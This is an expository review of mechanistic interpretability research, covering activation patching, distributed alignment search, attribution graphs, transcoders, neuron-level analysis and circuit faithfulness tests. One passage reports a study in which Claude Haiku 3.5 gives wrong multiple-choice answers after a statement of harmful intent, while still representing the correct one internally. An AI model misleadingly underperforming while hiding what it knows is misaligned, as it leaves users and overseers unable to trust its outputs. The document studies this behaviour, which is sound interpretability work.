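A small network in the original paper turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. Only the third number carries the input to the output. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, by turning (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). This direction combines the first number, which is disconnected from the output, with the second, which is dormant (0 for every input).

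Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third number. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector gives only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. The test therefore appears to reject the correct direction.

However, the same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction that combines the first two numbers, which is 40% of its effect. If both vectors are rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, both patches give 5 again. Neither version of the test singles out the third number. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions.

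The reply also disputes the results from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and took the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, for example when the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components usually produce the answer together, and three with similar effects could combine to reverse it.

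A head can have low accuracy on its own and still contribute jointly with other heads. Wu and colleagues got 0% for each individual head in layer 8, including its two S-inhibition heads, but accuracy fell most when they left either of those two out of the full set.

Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, so its success is not evidence of a general mechanism for recalling facts.

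The reply shows that a large disconnected part doesn't by itself make a direction wrong, but it doesn't account for the contrast between the whole MLP and the direction inside it. Makelov and colleagues' central point therefore still holds: a successful patch along a learned direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison between patching one direction and patching the whole activation into a general check. They prove that, when the output responds linearly, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the other directions moves the output the opposite way. In the two-dimensional example, patching along (1, 1)/√2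 raises the vertical coordinate by 2, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2, and patching the whole activation leaves it unchanged.

Normal training for distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards any increase in the probability of the target output, so it favours directions that overshoot the effect of copying the whole vector. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying only the part of the final residual stream along a DAS direction moved the output three times as far as copying the whole vector. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole vector.

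They also mapped six models layer by layer. At 4,630 locations, copying the whole activation had no clear effect in the expected direction, even when they copied it together with another part of the same layer. At 4,300 of these locations, DAS still found a direction in activation space that had an effect. Most of these effects were small and came largely from changes in where later heads attended.

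This makes benchmark rankings harder to interpret. On CausalGym, an earlier benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Methods that now beat DAS on an extension of MIB might isolate variables better or overshoot more. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole activation's effect next to that of every learned direction. An effect larger than the whole activation's does not prove that a direction is wrong, since the well-supported direction in GPT-2's residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

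### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, which assume that a network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this assumption, and there is evidence that networks store some information in curved or more complicated forms. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any invertible map in place of the rotation, they can match almost any network to any algorithm for the network's task.

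The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input and compute any variable of any algorithm from it. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The map then does the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network.

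Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the IOI task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. They trained a small invertible neural network in place of the rotation.

With this nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was near 100% even in randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. The 410M model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. With a rotation, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

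The maps had low accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or use it on new inputs. In a separate experiment with small networks, a nonlinear map also failed to match one of three proposed algorithms, scoring around 50%. Further tests suggested that the map was too small.

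Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information, and that nobody has a principled way to choose one. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Work from 2026 adds other restrictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, so the maps can't amplify a weak signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from an abstraction that already holds and identifies which changes of representation keep it valid, so it can't show that the original abstraction was right.

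Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show that linearity alone is not enough, because even a single direction can produce effects that the whole activation does not. They propose also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that location, but it remains an open question how to build this into the theory of causal abstraction. In the meantime, researchers can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model and test the result on new names. These checks would have exposed the misleading matches in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

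## Tracing features and neurons for a single prompt

Heads and MLP layers are easy to patch but often too large to interpret. Restoring an MLP layer may make a model answer "Seattle" again, but the layer computes many things at once, and the patch doesn't show which one produced the answer. Heads have the same problem, as the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that measures line width also links the two halves of a year. Distributed alignment search looks for directions in activation space, which are finer units, but only for a variable that someone has already proposed.

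Neurons are an obvious alternative, since each one's activation is a single number. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. If so, researchers need to train another network to recover the concepts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that does this. Given one prompt and no prior hypothesis, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect each other and the output.

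### A substitute for the MLPs

Sparse autoencoders find features but don't show how the model computes one feature from another. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Each feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. Its activation a is the dot product of e with the residual stream, or zero if that product is below a threshold. The feature then adds a × d to the output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one:

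estimated MLP output at layer L = sum of (activation × decoder vector for layer L) over all features in layers up to L

Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for Gemma-2-9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

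Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. This is easier to read but can hide part of what the model does. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show.

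Substituting the features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. A replacement that disagrees this often is a poor guide to the original, and its errors grow from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt.

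### Building the graph

For a given prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the original model and save its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder features that are active at each token.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the features' estimate.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their saved values.
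5. Calculate the direct effect of each node on every later one.
6. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

After step 4, the model's output on this prompt is exactly the same as the original's. Everything between two features is now linear, since the heads only take weighted averages with fixed weights and multiply them by fixed matrices. The effect of one feature on another is therefore a simple product:

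edge = activation of the source feature × weight between the two features

The weight adds up all the routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the heads' output-value matrices. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error term subtracts 0.4, the "say Austin" feature receives 2.8. This is above its threshold of 1, so its activation is 2.8.

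The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the method takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

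where I is the identity matrix. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes around nine in ten. Researchers then inspect the texts on which the remaining features are active, label the features, and group similar ones by hand. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released a software library for this kind of analysis.

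### Why an exact match is weak evidence

The corrected model always reproduces the original's output on the prompt because the error terms make up any difference. Suppose an MLP squares its input and a transcoder has learned to double it instead. For an input of 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error term is 3. If an earlier change lowers the input to 2, the error term stays at 3, so the corrected transcoder outputs 4 + 3 = 7 while the MLP outputs 4. Even a transcoder with no features would match the MLP on the original prompt, because the error term would be the MLP's whole output.

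A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires changing features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. They also made the same changes in the original and the corrected model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The graphs thus predict effects on nearby layers better than on distant ones.

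### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude Haiku 3.5. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct association between the two cities.

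The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which activated "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which also supported "say Austin".

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, setting their activations to a negative multiple of the normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from outputting a capital.

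They then replaced the state, using "California" features from a graph for the same question about Oakland. Inhibiting the "Texas" features and activating the "California" ones in the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps with other places sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the place wasn't a US state.

Sacramento is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so the swap alone can't show whether the features represent California or Sacramento. The evidence that they represent California comes from the texts on which they are active and from their position in the graph, before the features that promote a particular city. A stricter test would take the California features from a prompt with a different answer, such as a question about the state's largest city.

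Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. The method holds the model's activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer have to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. They also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases, including the planning of rhymes, come from that quarter.

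### Measuring the unexplained part

Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path that leads back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with two scores:

- **Completeness** is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, averaged so that influential nodes count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

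Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error term, and the feature gets 70% from the prompt's tokens and 30% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / 1.9, or about 0.81. Partly explained paths count toward the completeness score, while each additional step on a path can lower the replacement score.

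On one example prompt, the graph from the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Pruning lowers completeness because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt whose answer is an acronym, mild pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

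On unusual text, error terms can make up nearly the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

### Inactive features and features that are too specific

A graph includes only active features, but sometimes an answer depends on a feature being inactive. Claude Haiku 3.5 has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why these features are off, but they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about the made-up "Michael Batkin", where they were active. This method works when a researcher already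 suspects what to compare.

Features can also be too specific. Claude Haiku 3.5 completed twelve prompts with "during", but each feature that promoted the word covered only some of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features. Grouping features by hand makes a single graph readable, but makes it harder to tell whether the same mechanism operates on another prompt.

### Explaining where attention goes

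The largest gap in the original graphs comes from freezing the attention patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that information from the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main step in induction. On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it found that option. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention frozen when they tested features, so those tests could not reveal effects on attention.

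Later work explains attention with pairs of features, as the HeadVis tool does. If a head's query and key are each a sum of contributions from features, the attention score splits into one term per pair:

score = sum of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight of the pair)

Researchers at Anthropic describe a method called QK attribution in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online publication. They also record how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. The method's decomposition leaves a remainder because the features don't capture the whole residual stream.

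Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025 used the method to study why Claude Haiku 3.5 withholds answers from people who say they intend harm. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions in the test. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

In 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still represented which answer was right. The heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option, so the interference had happened by that point, rather than in a later layer that reversed a correct selection.

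The cause seemed to be a feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. At the answer-selecting heads, this feature in the query interacted negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

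An invented example shows how this can redirect attention. Suppose the query contains "need an answer" with an activation of 2 and "refuse" with an activation of 3. The key at the right option contains "correct answer" at 1.5 and "harm" at 1, while the wrong option has "correct answer" at 0.5 and no "harm". The pair weights are 1 and −0.8:

| Pair of features | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
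| "Need an answer" and "correct answer" | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 |
| "Refuse" and "harm" | 3 × 1 × (−0.8) = −2.4 | 3 × 0 × (−0.8) = 0 |
| Total attention score | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The head now attends more to the wrong option, although the information about which option is correct has not changed. Without the "refuse" feature, the scores would be 3.0 and 1.0.

In the real model, steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. The evidence for the harm features is weaker. Suppressing the identified harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Several features may detect harm together, and parts of the residual stream that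 the features don't capture also interacted with the refusal feature. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

### The return to neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and they leave errors, so it matters whether they are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did better than neurons on all their measures, but they tested neurons only after setting weak activations to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research organisation Transluce, criticises Ameisen and colleagues for not running the same gradient-based tracing on neurons.

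Other comparisons had wrongly treated each entry of the MLP's output vector as a neuron in their baseline, but the model has already mixed the neurons together at that point. The Transluce researchers used the neurons themselves, before this mixing, which made circuits in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

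The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference when the other neurons were held at their average activations. Removing those 200 eliminated most of that preference.

The study also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Tracing found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups as in Claude Haiku 3.5, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening each group changed the model's top answer in five of six cases, in ways that fitted the labels. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

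The tidy grouping is not strong evidence that the whole circuit is this readable, because people chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions. Some labels were also loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group had a description about words ending in "un". A test on 50 such questions is more convincing. In most of them, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

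### Transcoder features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) offered an explanation for why neurons work so well. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of one neuron. These neuron features were a minority, but they were active much more often than other features. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

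The neuron features also seem to reflect the MLP better than the rest of the transcoder does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored 0.05. The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting values. Only 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

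Which replacement model does best depends on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and trained a small linear correction for its output. This method matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP's output vector less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Part of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

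Learned features still have advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that represent specific two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. A classifier using one neuron could distinguish the phrases with high accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would miss most of this difference.

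In another case, Gemma 3 4B had no single neuron for "red" when translating the Russian word. It used three neurons that also respond to other things, whereas transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean representation of "red". Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only when strongly active. Gemma Scope, a family of published transcoders, also had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical graph sizes.

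These findings mostly concern per-layer transcoders for models without separate experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic's graphs use, only preliminarily. In two small examples, features that wrote to several layers were less similar to neurons, which may mean that their connections across layers don't match the original computation.

### How many neurons have a clear meaning?

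In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimated that about 90% of these units in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how far one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

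The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more definite tests using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron.

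In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons write instead of what activates them. A neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its output can have a stable meaning even when its inputs look unrelated. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promoted "John", a word that its automatic description did not mention. Using the J-lens to interpret the outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

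Even if most neurons have clear meanings, a model may use too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons left out an MLP that processes every token. With that MLP included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18%.

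These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to account for the choice between two forms of a verb, while predicting the next word involves grammar, topic, style and much else. The counts suggest that explaining everything a large model does on one token would be much harder than tracing one behaviour.

Neurons are useful in practical work because they need no training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that its public database of model components now included 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Anthropic's interpretability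 team has meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose whole models and towards present-day safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Researchers can use features and neurons together. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest initializing a transcoder with the directions of the model's neurons instead of random ones. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features with an encoder similar to a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training converged faster. Such a transcoder could keep the neurons that are already clear and combine others where a concept such as "red" is spread over several.

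## Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

The obvious way to test a circuit of heads, features or neurons is to ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour survives. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each sentence template, so the replacements kept information about grammar but not about which name occurs twice. They left each circuit head intact only at the token position where they thought it acted, so the 26 heads make up 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position. They left all the MLPs intact.

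### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is intact. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit after the researcher also ablates a set K of the circuit's components. Wang and colleagues used three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
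- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same components.
- Minimality: for every component v, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for at least one K, so each component matters in some situation.

Faithfulness is not enough when a model has spare parts. Suppose two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, feed into an OR, so that either one gives a logit difference of 3 and losing both gives 0. A researcher who has found only C₁ would see this:

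| Components ablated in both | C₁ alone | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All of C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

C₁ is perfectly faithful, but it omits half of the mechanism. The second row shows this, because the model still works without C₁. The example also shows why the minimality formula includes K. In the circuit that contains both halves, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing, since C₂ still gives the answer. If the researcher ablates C₂ first, removing the same component lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

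On the IOI task, F(M) was 3.56 and the faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common. The circuit did better on minimality. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some K, though for several heads the effect was small.

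A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would favour the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because its performance fell much more than the model's did. The adversarial search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

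### Testing the account of each part

These criteria test whether a set of components is sufficient, but not whether the description of each component is right. If a head carries a name but the researcher believes it carries a position, the mistake doesn't change the circuit's score, because the test leaves the head's normal output in place.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the descriptions of what each component does. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which inputs are equivalent for each component, then replaces the component's activation with one from a randomly chosen equivalent input. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis gets its activation from an arbitrary input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

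Suppose the hypothesis is that the duplicate token heads pass on only the position of the first "John". Replacing their output in the original sentence with their output on "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to" should then not lower the logit difference, because the repeated name is in the same place. If it does, the heads also carry something else, such as the name itself. Causal scrubbing applies this kind of test to the whole hypothesis at once, whereas Wang and colleagues applied it to a few groups of heads by swapping position and name signals.

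Like the expanded graph in path patching, the full test needs a separate input for every path through the model, and the number of paths soon becomes enormous. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) consider the test often intractable for that reason and left it out of their experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

Any of these tests can also mislead if researchers report only an average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

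| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
| Prompt 2 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 186% |

Dividing one average by the other gives 100%, although the circuit is wrong by 2 on both prompts. Averaging the two percentages gives 186%. Wang and colleagues used the first method for their 87%, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives a substantially higher figure for the same circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst cases.

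### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or connections, what they put in place of the original activations, and whether they treated token positions separately, among other things. To see how much such choices matter, Miller and colleagues varied them on the IOI circuit:

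- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered it, although the difference was statistically reliable only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Sentences in which the repeated name comes first scored higher than those in which it comes second.
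- The more sentences went into the averages, the higher the score.

The first result is the most serious problem for the circuit, because Wang and colleagues described specific connections at specific positions, and ablating at that level comes closest to testing their claim. If they had seen scores far above 100%, they might have looked for missing components and found a different circuit.

Two methods can give different results because they test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler rather than from training, so its algorithm is known. At each token, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to work out token positions. Patching that connection from another prompt has no effect, because token positions are the same in every prompt. Setting it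 to zero destroys the position information and breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

An earlier study had tested three search algorithms on this model and one other. It defined the correct circuit as the connections that matter under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched using patched activations or estimates of their effects, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the connections that matter under patching, and adapted two of the algorithms to rank connections rather than components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

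The same applies to IOI. Averaging activations over other sentences with names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to include the components that work this out, whereas a circuit found with zero ablation would. The MIB benchmark has since standardised on one ablation method, which makes search methods comparable but leaves the scores just as dependent on that choice.

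### Circuits that passed and failed

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about half the time (between 40 and 60%).
- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
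- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two are the known circuits of compiled models. The other four come from trained models: IOI, induction, a "greater-than" circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

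| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two circuits that failed every test are from GPT-2 small, while the induction and Python circuits are from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the greater-than circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

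Failing the equivalence test does not necessarily mean that a circuit scores very differently from the model, because the test considers how often the model scores higher and ignores the size of the gap. A circuit that scored 3.55 whenever the model scored 3.56 would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass. Passing the first two tests means only that the researchers detected no difference, and they did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

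The failed circuits were still far better than chance. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen connections from the rest of the model.

One result casts doubt on judging a circuit by the damage that ablating it causes. On the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a matched prompt changed the output more than replacing the entire model's activations did. This did not happen with zero ablation. A fully replaced model behaves as it normally would on the matched prompt, whereas a partly replaced one mixes signals from two prompts, which may be more disruptive.

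### Many explanations that all pass

A circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

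A single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose it outputs 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any output above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as it also fits the later neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for each in the network. They found both, and 159 different ways of matching gates to neurons had perfect interchange accuracy.

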